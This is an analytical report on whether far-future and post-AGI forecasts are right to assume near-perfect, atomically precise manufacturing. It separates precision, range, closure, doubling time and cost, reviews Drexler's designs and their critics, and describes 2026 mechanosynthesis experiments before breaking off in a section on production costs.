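# Near-perfect manufacturing as an assumption in far-future and post-AGI forecasts

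## What near-perfect manufacturing means

Near-perfect manufacturing is the ability to build almost any object with nearly every atom in its intended place, quickly and at almost no cost, using machines that can also build more of themselves. Nobody can do this today, but people who write about the far future, or about the years after AI matches human thinking, often assume that industry will achieve it. Much of what they predict depends on this assumption, including plenty for everyone, economies that double in size within weeks, clouds of solar collectors around the Sun, and probes sent to other galaxies.

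*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Forethought labels as rough, makes a fairly typical version of the assumption. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots take over the physical work and robot factories build more robot factories. Forethought tentatively estimates that the early doublings would take about a year each. Finally, very small machines "build arbitrary structures within physical limits", and the stock of machines might double in days or weeks. Forethought expects this last stage because small things are quicker to build. Bacteria multiply faster than large organisms, and a small object has more surface for its mass, so it can take in material faster. These reasons support the predicted speed but not the claim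 that the machines could build "arbitrary structures", and Forethought notes that bacteria may be too simple to work their way up to complex machines.

Others expect this sooner. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or ships that fly at nearly the speed of light, a year or two after it started working on inventions.

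### Placing atoms by design

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) means making products in which every atom, or nearly every atom, is where a designer chose to put it. Umbrello and Baum (2018), who assess how APM would affect society in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, note that it does not exist and may not be feasible.

Almost all present industry works differently. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who did the most to popularise APM, drew the contrast in his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A Stone Age toolmaker knocked chips of billions of trillions of atoms off a flint. A foundry pours molten metal into a mould, and a machinist cuts the casting down to size. They control an object's outer shape to within some tolerance, while heat and chemistry determine where the atoms inside end up. Drexler calls this "bulk technology" and includes chip-making in it. Scientific American's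 *The Art of Building Small* explains that chip makers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it, strip away the parts that the light struck and then work on the exposed silicon. The pattern is extremely fine, but it still positions atoms in large groups rather than individually.

Chemists get every atom right in small molecules by mixing ingredients that react in the desired way, without holding anything in place. This also works for long chains, because a growing chain has only one free end where the next piece can attach. It mostly fails for a lumpy molecule with, say, a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, because nothing in the stirred liquid directs the reaction to the one atom the chemist wants to replace.

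Living cells come closer. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order set by a strand of RNA, and the chain then folds into a definite shape. Umbrello and Baum take this as proof of principle for APM. But a ribosome handles only amino acids and adds them only to the end of a chain. Drexler observes that no cell makes diamond fibre. He proposed the assembler, a programmable molecular arm that would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until a bond formed, then would move to the next spot. Chemists call this kind of positioned reaction mechanosynthesis.

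Laboratories can do parts of this. Researchers can move single atoms to exact locations with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a needle-sharp tip over a surface. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows an atomically precise biomolecular structure of about half a million atoms that formed quickly and cheaply by self-assembly. In 2026, a mailing-list post titled *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades* quoted a new paper that reports control over both the location and the chemistry when building carbon structures by mechanosynthesis.

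Whether any of this counts as APM depends on the definition. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy excludes both the microscopes and structures folded from DNA because neither allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. That rule is sensible for predicting when factories will change, but it combines several abilities in one term. This report uses APM to mean precision alone and names the wider abilities separately. The field is young on either definition. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes it as still in its early stages, with uses largely in specialised areas.

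### From von Neumann to Drexler

The ideas of a machine that copies itself and a machine that places atoms developed separately. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, by 1948 he had an abstract design with a tape of instructions and three units. One unit builds whatever machine the tape describes, a second copies the tape, and a third coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, the apparatus builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. The design uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy without interpreting. Otherwise, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. The same design can also build other machines, so von Neumann's constructor was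 general-purpose from the start.

*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), written by von Neumann's editor, describes his first model of a self-reproducing machine. The machine floats on an endless lake among unlimited numbers of ready-made switches, girders, cutters and welders, and picks out the parts it needs. Burks warns that the model suits questions of logic and control but not the chemistry or physics of reproduction. Von Neumann soon replaced the lake with a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. He showed that a machine can contain enough organisation to copy itself, but neither version deals with how a real one would mine and refine materials, power itself or make repairs.

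The physicist Richard Feynman discussed manufacturing at very small scales in a December 1959 lecture, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. He imagined remote-controlled mechanical hands that build a set of hands a quarter of their size, which then build another set a quarter of that size. Six such steps reach about 1/4,000 scale, and if every hand makes ten smaller ones at each step, the last step produces a million hands. A billion lathes at that scale would together use less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe, so Feynman proposed "a billion tiny factories" all drilling and stamping at once. He also asked what would happen if people could arrange the atoms themselves "one by one the way we want them", within the limits of chemical stability. He saw nothing in physics that ruled this out. He noted that a machine 100 atoms high need only be accurate to half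 a percent to match its neighbour exactly, because it cannot be 100.3 atoms high.

Drexler combined the two ideas in his popular book *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that an assembler could build almost anything that natural law allows, "including more assemblers", and he expected the consequences to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) added calculations of positioning errors, friction, heat and manufacturing costs. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) summarise the factory that Drexler designed on paper in *Nanosystems*. Small organic molecules enter in solution. Sorting devices pick them out and orient them, and molecular mills join them into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms then join the blocks into bigger blocks, and larger, slower arms join those, through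 ten stages in all. The factory would make a product of about a kilogram roughly every hour.

In 2004, Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix argued for desktop factories instead of microscopic machines that copy themselves. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* records this change; it comes from the Foresight Institute, a group Drexler co-founded that promotes nanotechnology. In a 2013 opinion piece, published the same year as his book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler compared atomically precise manufacturing (APM) to 3D printing with "lower cost, greater speed, and enormously greater scope". The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes him as expecting a change as deep as the Industrial Revolution "but unfolding at Internet speeds", and doubts that it would come so suddenly. Drexler has lately put more emphasis on how much work remains. His newsletter piece *AI has unblocked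 progress toward generative nanotechnologies* calls the physical principles straightforward but the chain of required developments long, with AI setting the pace.

### Five properties that travel together

Near-perfect manufacturing, then, is a package, and it helps to take it apart. It contains at least five properties.

Precision is how reliably atoms end up in their designed positions. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's target of one error in a trillion operations. A kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a machine that placed them one at a time at that error rate would still misplace about fifty trillion.

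Range is the variety of things the same equipment can make. Even Drexler never claimed it would be unlimited. Freitas and Merkle quote his statement that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

Self-sufficiency is a property of a replicator, a machine or set of factories that can build a copy of itself from raw materials. Engineers measure it as closure, the share of its parts, by mass or by kind, that the replicator can make. The two measures can differ widely. A robot factory that made every beam and motor but bought its computer chips would score very high by mass and rather lower by kind. Closure also applies to the whole set of machines. Forethought does not expect any single robot to copy itself, and no part of the factory design in *Nanosystems* could do so.

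Speed here means doubling time, the time a stock of machines or an economy takes to double, rather than output. Drexler's desktop factory would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram an hour. It would double in about an hour, but only if, as Freitas and Merkle note, it could make all of its own components.

Cost here means marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit once the means of making it exist. It excludes the cost of inventing and building the first factory. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy* gives a figure of tens of cents per kilogram for molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum describe the hope as an effectively infinite supply at negligible production cost.

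People conflate these properties for understandable reasons, since in Drexler's scheme each one supports another. An arm that places a million atoms a second, one at a time, would need more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon. Doing it in an hour would take about 10¹⁶ arms. At a thousand arms per cubic micrometre, these would fit in some 14 cubic centimetres, but only other arms could plausibly build that many. Starting from one arm, that takes about 54 doublings. Speed therefore depends on closure, and so does cost. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* arrives at a low price by assuming that the raw materials are bulk chemicals and that the process makes its own equipment.

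But the support is particular to that scheme. Elsewhere the properties come apart quite easily.

A chip factory is about the most precise kind of factory in industry, but it works to a precision of nanometres, not single atoms. It takes years to build, costs billions of dollars, makes one family of products and makes none of its own tools. A scanning tunnelling microscope is more precise but far too slow for manufacturing. Placing one atom per second, it would take about a hundred million times the age of the universe to assemble a kilogram of carbon.

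A bacterium has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its machinery works at the molecular scale with few mistakes; Drexler notes that some cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in a hundred billion operations. It builds all its own parts from simple nutrients, and some species double within hours. Genetic engineers can reprogram it to make insulin. But its range is narrow, because it makes little besides the molecules of life. Small changes to its genes won't enable it to make a bridge or a solar panel.

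In Forethought's second stage, robots mine ore, roll steel, wind motors and assemble more robots, without placing individual atoms precisely. If this economy needed no human labour and could make all its own parts, it could grow much faster than any economy in history, using machine tools similar to today's. Forethought's estimate of about a year per doubling assumes roughly present physical technology controlled by cheap and abundant AI.

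### Technological maturity

Philosophers who write about the very long run often use a broader term, technological maturity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines it as attaining capabilities that give "economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that is feasible. He gives no date for reaching it and names no manufacturing method, but he says a mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes. He mentions molecular nanotechnology only as an example, alongside biotechnology, of a way to alter human bodies.

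Because the word "feasibly" limits the definition's maximum to what can be achieved, a civilization could be fully mature without a cheap, general-purpose machine for placing atoms if no one can build one. Someone who argues from maturity to near-perfect manufacturing therefore needs a premise about how high that maximum is, in addition to any argument that humanity will reach it. The definition also covers the five properties unevenly. "Productivity" relates to cost and "control over nature" to precision and range, but a society could satisfy both and still take a generation to double its industry.

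### Doubling time

Of the five properties, doubling time is the one where forecasters differ by the largest factors, and the arithmetic is simple. If a stock of machines grows at a continuous rate *g*, its doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

so growth of 3.5 percent a year means a doubling about every twenty years. To grow from a starting mass *m* to a final mass *M* takes log₂(*M*/*m*) doublings, and the total time is that number multiplied by *T*.

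A seed of a billion kilograms of machinery, about the weight of a hundred Eiffel Towers, would need 48 doublings to weigh roughly as much as Mercury, the planet that designers of solar swarms usually want to use as raw material. Those doublings would bring the seed to 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, compared with Mercury's 3.3 × 10²³.

| Doubling time | Comparable case | Time for 48 doublings |
|---|---|---|
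| 1 hour | Drexler's desktop factory, on paper | 2 days |
| 1 week | Forethought's final stage | about 11 months |
| 1 year | Forethought's first robot factories | 48 years |
| 6 years | latest doubling of the world's robots | 288 years |
| 20 years | an economy growing 3.5 percent a year | about 960 years |

The mass of the seed has little effect on the total time. A seed a thousand times lighter needs only ten more doublings, which take ten weeks in the second row and two centuries in the last. The total time is proportional to the doubling time. The table also assumes that energy and raw material never run short, and that the machines make every part they need. If they made 99 percent of their own mass and imported the rest, the imports would come to about 3 × 10²¹ kilograms by the end, or twice the mass of Earth's oceans.

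Readers of any forecast can therefore ask which of the five properties its conclusion needs, and how much of each. The claim that collectors could eventually surround the Sun is compatible with any row of the table, because the Sun will shine for billions of years. The claim that they will surround it within ten years of the first robot factory requires a doubling time under eleven weeks and closure very near 100 percent. So far, neither claim gives a reason why each atom must be in its place.

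## Why forecasts assume it

Few forecasters claim to know how to build a near-perfect factory, so they argue for the assumption indirectly. Some reason that research will eventually achieve everything physics allows. Others point to living cells, machines that engineers have designed on paper, or AI systems that could do centuries of research in a few years. These arguments support different assumed capabilities, and only the argument from AI gives a reason to expect any of them soon.

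### If research never stops

The most general argument rests on what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the Technological Completion Conjecture. If scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", he conjectures, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Applied to manufacturing, the argument goes like this:

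1. Research and development will not effectively cease.
2. If they don't, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
3. Near-perfect manufacturing is such a capability, and some possible technology could provide it.
4. So humanity will obtain near-perfect manufacturing.

The second premise is the conjecture itself. Bostrom argues that funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. As instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. (Reading the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, whereas one laboratory can now read one in about a day.) Alternatively, another technology supplies the same capability indirectly.

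He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might break no physical law but be too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continues.

The premise that research continues is fairly safe over long periods. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom considers a stable global regime that blocks new technology. He argues that the longer the period, the more likely something is to end the standstill, either by restarting progress or by destroying civilization.

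The premise about manufacturing is much less safe, because near-perfect manufacturing requires five properties at once. Each might be obtainable separately even if no single system can have them all. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter from a National Research Council review requested by the US Congress, gives a small example involving precision and speed. When molecules assemble themselves in a liquid, cooling the liquid lowers the error rate but soon makes the process unacceptably slow. Machines that hold their molecules in place might escape this trade-off, but they might also run into a different one, and the completion argument doesn't help determine whether they would.

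Retellings of the conjecture also tend to drop its qualifications. A wiki entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, gives it as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". This leaves out "important" and "basic", so it covers any physically possible feat, however elaborate or pointless. Bostrom's version is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so a civilization that could make excellent solar panels and strong materials in some other way could satisfy it without ever placing atoms one by one.

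Even if the completion argument works, it doesn't show that the capability will be affordable. Physicists have been able to turn bismuth into gold in a particle accelerator since 1980, but doing so costs vastly more than the gold is worth. A defender could reasonably answer that making a solar panel for a dollar is itself a capability and belongs on the list. But then the third premise has to include the claim that some possible technology makes solar panels for a dollar. That claim is the point in dispute, and the completion argument can't establish it, because the argument only concludes that feasible capabilities will eventually be achieved.

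Obtaining a capability also doesn't mean that anyone uses it, as Bostrom himself points out. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and then stopped, mainly because it cost too much.

The step from "eventually" to "soon" is weaker still. In a shorter chapter that appeared in the same year under the same title, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks doubters whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come quickly, and whether they think it still won't exist in fifty years, two hundred, or ten thousand. This is a good question, but a sceptic who accepts that the technology will exist in ten thousand years need not accept that it will exist this century. Bostrom rarely needs a date for his own purposes. The 2013 paper is about how much of the accessible universe humanity eventually puts to good use, so he calls a delay of several million years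 "brief".

He explains how one can be confident that something will happen without knowing when. Nobody may be able to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but she will predictably have arrived after five hours. This seems right. It also means that confidence about the far future does not support forecasts about the years just after AI matches human thinking, and that no finite delay could count as evidence against the conjecture.

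### What living cells prove

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied whether a civilization could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. To decide which future technologies they could take for granted, they adopted two working assumptions. The first is that in the long run "anything possible in the natural world can also be done under human control". The second is that any task that can be performed can be automated, including building new machines and factories.

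Cells copy themselves, so Armstrong and Sandberg use the assumption about nature to treat self-replicators as plausibly available "over the next few millennia, one way or another". They interpret "under human control" broadly enough to include reprogramming existing cells and modifying animal brains to do the thinking. On this reading the assumption is hard to dispute, since people have bred and co-opted organisms for thousands of years.

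Cells do prove something important. Since some bacteria copy themselves within hours, no law of physics forbids fast self-copying from raw materials. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the seed can be very small. The lightest bacterium they list weighs about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a solar-powered structure of several tonnes that makes more acorns, and its roots extract the minerals it needs from the ground. (The bacterium and the oak are not equally quick, however. An oak usually needs twenty years or more to bear its first acorns.)

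But cells are not proof that such a system could make whatever its owner wants. Organisms produce some stiff materials, such as bone, shell and tooth enamel, but they grow them in water, at mild temperatures, from a short list of minerals. No organism makes steel beams, copper windings or silicon chips, which are among the main components of a factory or a solar power station. An electric eel can deliver a pulse of several hundred volts, but no organism generates steady electric power on an industrial scale or sends it down a wire.

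A defender can reply that engineers can extend biology beyond its present range. The National Research Council describes several extensions: enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures, proteins with artificial amino acids, DNA that has metal atoms between its base pairs and can carry an electrical signal, and a biological rotary motor fitted with a chemical switch. It reports that many biotechnologists expect modified biology to become the basis of much future manufacturing.

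But extending the range of biology can reduce the self-sufficiency, or closure, that made it interesting. According to the same chapter, a bacterial ribosome will assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 different proteins and several RNA molecules. Other ribosomes, inside living cells, had to make those proteins first. The ability to self-copy belongs to the whole cell, so engineers who add a new component must either enable the cell to make it or keep supplying it, and a microbe with a metal part that it can't make is no longer a complete replicator.

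The assumption about automation avoids this problem by starting from human industry, which, with its workers included, already makes all of its own machines. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that replicators with a wide range of products can certainly exist, because a spaceship carrying several human couples, large databases and a factory would be able to build copies of itself. If machines can do every task the people do, the ship doesn't need to carry people. As further support, they cite a self-replicating lunar factory that NASA designed in 1980, and they expect later generations to do better.

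Many jobs could be automated but are not, because the machine would cost more than the worker or would need too much repair. This hardly matters for a study of what is possible over millennia, but it matters more for a forecast that gives a date.

There are thus two working examples of systems that make more of themselves, and they have different strengths.

| Property | Living cells | Human industry, workers included |
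|---|---|---|
| Precision | Molecular | Exact for small molecules, nanometres for chips, coarser elsewhere |
| Range | The molecules of life and a few minerals | Very wide |
| Self-sufficiency | Complete, given nutrients | Complete for the economy as a whole |
| Speed | Hours for some bacteria, decades for an oak | About twenty years at 3.5 percent growth |
| Cost | Low | Low for bulk goods, high for complex ones |

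Each column shows that its combination of properties is possible. Near-perfect manufacturing would combine the better entries from every row, which nothing in nature or industry does. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument doesn't depend on that combination existing. They argue that size alone doesn't rule out a project, even taking apart a planet, if the builders have energy, time, and equipment that can make more equipment.

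### From a physical bound to a forecast

Exploratory engineering means working out which machines known physics permits, without showing how or when anyone could build them. Bostrom uses Drexler's older name for it, "theoretical applied science", and considers it arguably the best method for judging technologies that don't exist yet. The engineer specifies an imaginary machine in some detail, then calculates from accepted physics whether it would hold together, how fast it would run and how hot it would get. If the calculation is right, the machine's performance is a lower bound on what technology could eventually achieve, even though no one can build the machine today.

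Drexler defends the method with the history of spaceflight. Early in the twentieth century, physics and some engineering analysis were enough to show attentive people that rockets could reach space, decades before any did. The National Research Council makes the same comparison, citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space with rockets. But in the same sentence it also compares Drexler's work to studies of space elevators, which would hang from orbit on cables made of carbon nanotubes. Both ideas began as sound calculations, but rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

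Armstrong and Sandberg aim for techniques that are compatible with known physics and that human scientists could plausibly reach, but they acknowledge that compatibility is much easier to show. They give Drexler's designs as an example, since it is easy to see that current physics allows the machines and far harder to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build them. They apply this distinction when they consider how small a replicator could be. The lightest design they cite, a molecular assembler, weighs about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Since no known engineering path leads to it, they use it only as a lower limit on mass and assume a far heavier replicator.

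Some forecasts drop the conditions attached to their figures. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists performance figures from *Nanosystems*, including a doubling time for capital of under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. Drexler calculated that a production system built to his designs could double that quickly if its parts worked as he modelled them. Without that condition, the claim becomes that physics allows production to double in three hours. Adding the completion conjecture turns it into a description of any technologically mature civilization, and adding an AI that speeds up research turns it into a forecast for a particular decade. All four claims use the same figure, but the evidence for it has not improved since the first.

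The National Research Council objects that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". Strong three-dimensional structures might be easy to make, "but only by using tools that do not yet exist", and those tools are themselves structures of the same kind. So even a flawless model of the finished factory leaves out the sequence of cruder machines that would have to be built first.

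A plan that needs many things to go right looks fragile, but Armstrong and Sandberg reasonably reply, in defense of their own scheme, that most of the requirements have alternatives. Suppose a plan has ten independent requirements, each with a 90 percent chance of being met. The chance of meeting all ten is about 35 percent. If each requirement has a second, independent way of being met that is equally promising, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Criticizing one particular design therefore does little to undermine the plan.

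This reply holds only to the extent that the alternatives are independent, and for near-perfect manufacturing many of them aren't. Different designs for the arm, the feedstock or the power supply all need a system that can make nearly all its own parts and keep its error rate low, so they would all fail if such a system proved impossible.

Whether a bound is enough also depends on its purpose. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens when the galaxy has had so much time to produce them. A plausible bound is nearly enough for that, because they need only show that some civilization, somewhere in millions of galaxies, could have managed intergalactic travel at some point in the last few billion years. Someone who predicts what one civilization will do within ten years needs far more than a bound, even if the calculation is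 the same.

### Research at machine speed

Most recent forecasts rely on AI to argue that near-perfect manufacturing will arrive soon rather than eventually. In his shorter 2009 chapter, Bostrom calls superintelligent machines the last invention that people would need to make, since they would surpass human brains in all intellectual work, including technological creativity. If near-perfect manufacturing is feasible and all that is missing is a great deal of clever design work, enough of these machines should complete that work quickly. Cotra's expectation of molecular nanotechnology within a year or two is a version of this argument.

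The main objection is that research isn't all thinking. Somebody must run the experiments, build the instruments and construct the first plant. Let *T* be the time human researchers would need for the whole programme, and let *f* be the share of that time which goes on physical work that AI can't hurry. Even if AI does all the thinking instantly, the programme still takes

*fT*

so the speed-up can never exceed 1/*f*. Take a programme that would occupy human researchers for a century. If half of the time is physical work, AI shortens it to fifty years. If a tenth is, AI shortens it to ten. To finish within two years, the physical share has to be 2 percent or less.

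Believers in a fast transition answer that *f* isn't fixed. Better researchers would choose more informative experiments, simulate many of the others, run thousands of laboratories at once, and waste less time on equipment that doesn't work. All of this is plausible and could reduce the physical share a lot.

The argument for a short delay is weaker when experiments have to happen one after another. If people can make precise tools only with slightly less precise tools, each generation must exist before work on the next can properly begin. Suppose twenty generations separate today's instruments from a general-purpose assembler, and each takes three months to build, test and debug. Reaching the assembler would then take five years, however many laboratories work in parallel. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the argument depends on the total time being short, and forecasters seldom say why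 it should be.

If the technology works as hoped, building factories would take less time than it first appears, because people would have to build only the first self-copying factory by other means. Almost all of the delay would come before that factory was complete. After that, how fast production grew would depend on the doubling time. A forecaster can therefore be right about the final speed and still be wrong about the date by decades.

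How much AI helps also depends on why progress has been slow so far, which experts disagree about. Drexler wrote in 2013 that the greatest obstacles were institutional and informational rather than scientific. He said too few people understood the prospects and research programmes weren't aiming at the right objectives, though he added that the path would not be short. Open Philanthropy reports that Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. AI researchers could remove the main obstacle simply by working on the problem if Drexler is right, but they would still face the same difficult experiments if Jones is.

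### Chemists, committees and funders

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposals was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would have to hold several atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. He argued that the fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to one would not always detach at the right moment.

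In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring one reactive molecule to a surface, and ordinary chemistry would complete the reaction. He cited enzymes and ribosomes as evidence that molecular machines can direct reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that no water-based system could make steel or silicon crystals.

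Each was partly right. The ribosome refutes a general claim that molecular machines can't control where bonds form, but it doesn't show that a dry, rigid machine could do so for diamond or metal. None of the people Open Philanthropy consulted suggested that the exchange had settled whether APM is feasible.

The National Research Council looked at the question more systematically in 2006. Its committee reported no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at atomic dimensions. It also did a simple extrapolation: if chip makers kept halving their smallest features roughly every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about forty years, or around 2046. (The committee warned that this depended on factors nobody could predict. And atomic patterning of chips would deliver precision, but not range or self-copying.)

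The committee was non-committal about general-purpose manufacturing. It wrote that the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects practically. It acknowledged Drexler's technical arguments that all of these were attainable, but found them hard to evaluate because many of the underlying ideas had no laboratory demonstration. It said the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory.

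Drexler later described this assessment as favourable, which is generous, since the committee neither endorsed his figures nor found a specific mistake in them. A calculation that has survived review but has not been tested is in only a slightly better position than one that has failed.

For its 2015 review, which it called a shallow investigation, Open Philanthropy spoke with five people who knew the subject, including Drexler. It found no scientific consensus on whether APM is feasible even in principle, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the interviewees thought some form of APM was plausible, but they differed over which. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only for a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that engineers could get from soft, watery molecular machines to hard, dry ones, although he couldn't rule it out.

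They also disagreed about dates. Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that APM powerful enough to change society might take as little as a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it later. More than a decade has passed without that investment and agreement, so Drexler and Phoenix's estimate remains untested.

A 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering was more dismissive. It found no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines could exist, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. Open Philanthropy gives this limited weight because only two pages of the report discuss the idea, and they seem to address Drexler's early picture of free-roaming assemblers rather than his later factories.

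Expert opinion therefore justifies taking the possibility seriously, but not assuming it. The question stayed open partly because few people worked on it. Umbrello and Baum note that APM was central to the founding of nanotechnology as a research topic, but that nanotechnologists later played it down in favour of more modest goals.

### What laboratories can do in 2026

Researchers have moved single atoms since 1989, when a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper. Arrangements like these can be large, but they are flat, and their atoms are fairly easy to move. Building a strong solid is harder because it requires forming specific covalent bonds, the kind that hold diamond and silicon together, in specific places.

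The most advanced results of this kind come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing and has funding from the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle have co-written some of its research. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon.

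Their apparatus is an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. They scatter tall, three-legged molecules over a silicon surface and hold a flat-topped silicon chip above them, instead of bringing one sharp metal tip to a flat surface. Each molecule that stands upright acts as both a tip for viewing the chip and a tool for working on it. The molecule carries two carbon atoms at its top, under a protective iodine cap.

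The chip starts with a hydrogen coating that makes it unreactive. The researchers use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms at the target, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond. They strip the iodine from a tool, line the tool up under the target and switch off the voltage. Then they lower the chip, pull it back and take an image, and repeat this 50 picometres deeper each time, less than half the length of the carbon pair. Eventually the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip back, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

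| Operation | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 | 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 | 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four atoms | 45 | 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 | 32 | 84% |

The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. If the rates in the table are independent, carrying out all four operations on a bare site produces the intended eight-atom structure about 70 percent of the time.

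A companion paper from June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), bears directly on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. On silicon without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, much as Smalley had feared. A hydrogen coating and a prepared site raised the success rate to 93 percent. A modified tool, with shorter legs and carbon in place of one germanium atom, did the reverse job, removing a silicon atom in all 163 attempts (63 at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin). The researchers used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, cutting an L-shaped pit. At least for these few reactions, stickiness seems to depend on choosing the right bonds for each job and isn't a general barrier.

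The same experiments suggest some caution about how far AI could replace laboratory work with calculation. The outcome depends on which of two bonds breaks first as the tool withdraws. Blue and colleagues calculated the bond strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of about half a percent, and wrote that this small gap made the product hard to predict. By their calculation, the weaker bond, between carbon and silicon, should usually break and leave the carbon on the tool. On the prepared surface, however, the other bond nearly always broke. Better computation may settle such cases in future, but here the researchers learned the answer by experiment.

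These results are progress in precision, but they use microscopes, the approach that most of Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought less promising. Drexler, Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone preferred to start with soft biological materials such as folded DNA, and only Moriarty was more enthusiastic about microscopes.

Current experiments are still very far from what *Nanosystems* describes. Cowie and colleagues failed in about one attempt in fifteen, while Drexler's target is one error in a trillion operations. He also wanted each device to perform more than a million operations a second. Microscope images commonly take minutes, and the Ottawa procedure needs a new image after every step of the approach. If a single placement takes ten minutes, Drexler's device would be about 600 million times faster. So far, researchers have made only carbon pairs, short chains and pits a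 few atoms across, with the pairs and chains on one kind of silicon surface, and all of this work was done in high vacuum at 77 kelvin or below. Each tool molecule delivers a single pair of atoms, and then the researchers move to a fresh one. Chemists make those molecules in ordinary flasks, so the apparatus doesn't yet produce any of its own parts.

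## How cheap production can become

A factory that worked exactly as *Nanosystems* describes would still cost something to run. Forecasters often write that its products would have "near-zero marginal cost", which could mean ten dollars a kilogram or a hundredth of a cent. Estimating what a future civilisation could afford requires a cost per kilogram, and physics and present prices are enough for a rough one.

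### What remains when labour is free

Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, estimates that a ten-kilogram household machine could make goods for about a dollar a kilogram in 2005 prices, assuming it produces a kilogram an hour, runs half the time and lasts ten years. Of this, 70 cents pays for feedstock gas, 10 cents for the machine, and 20 cents for taxes, licences, financing and similar charges. He doesn't count energy separately, presumably because gases such as propane and acetylene contain plenty of it. Carbon is cheap, but Freitas lists silicon, supplied as silane gas, at $110 a kilogram and germanium at $1,150.

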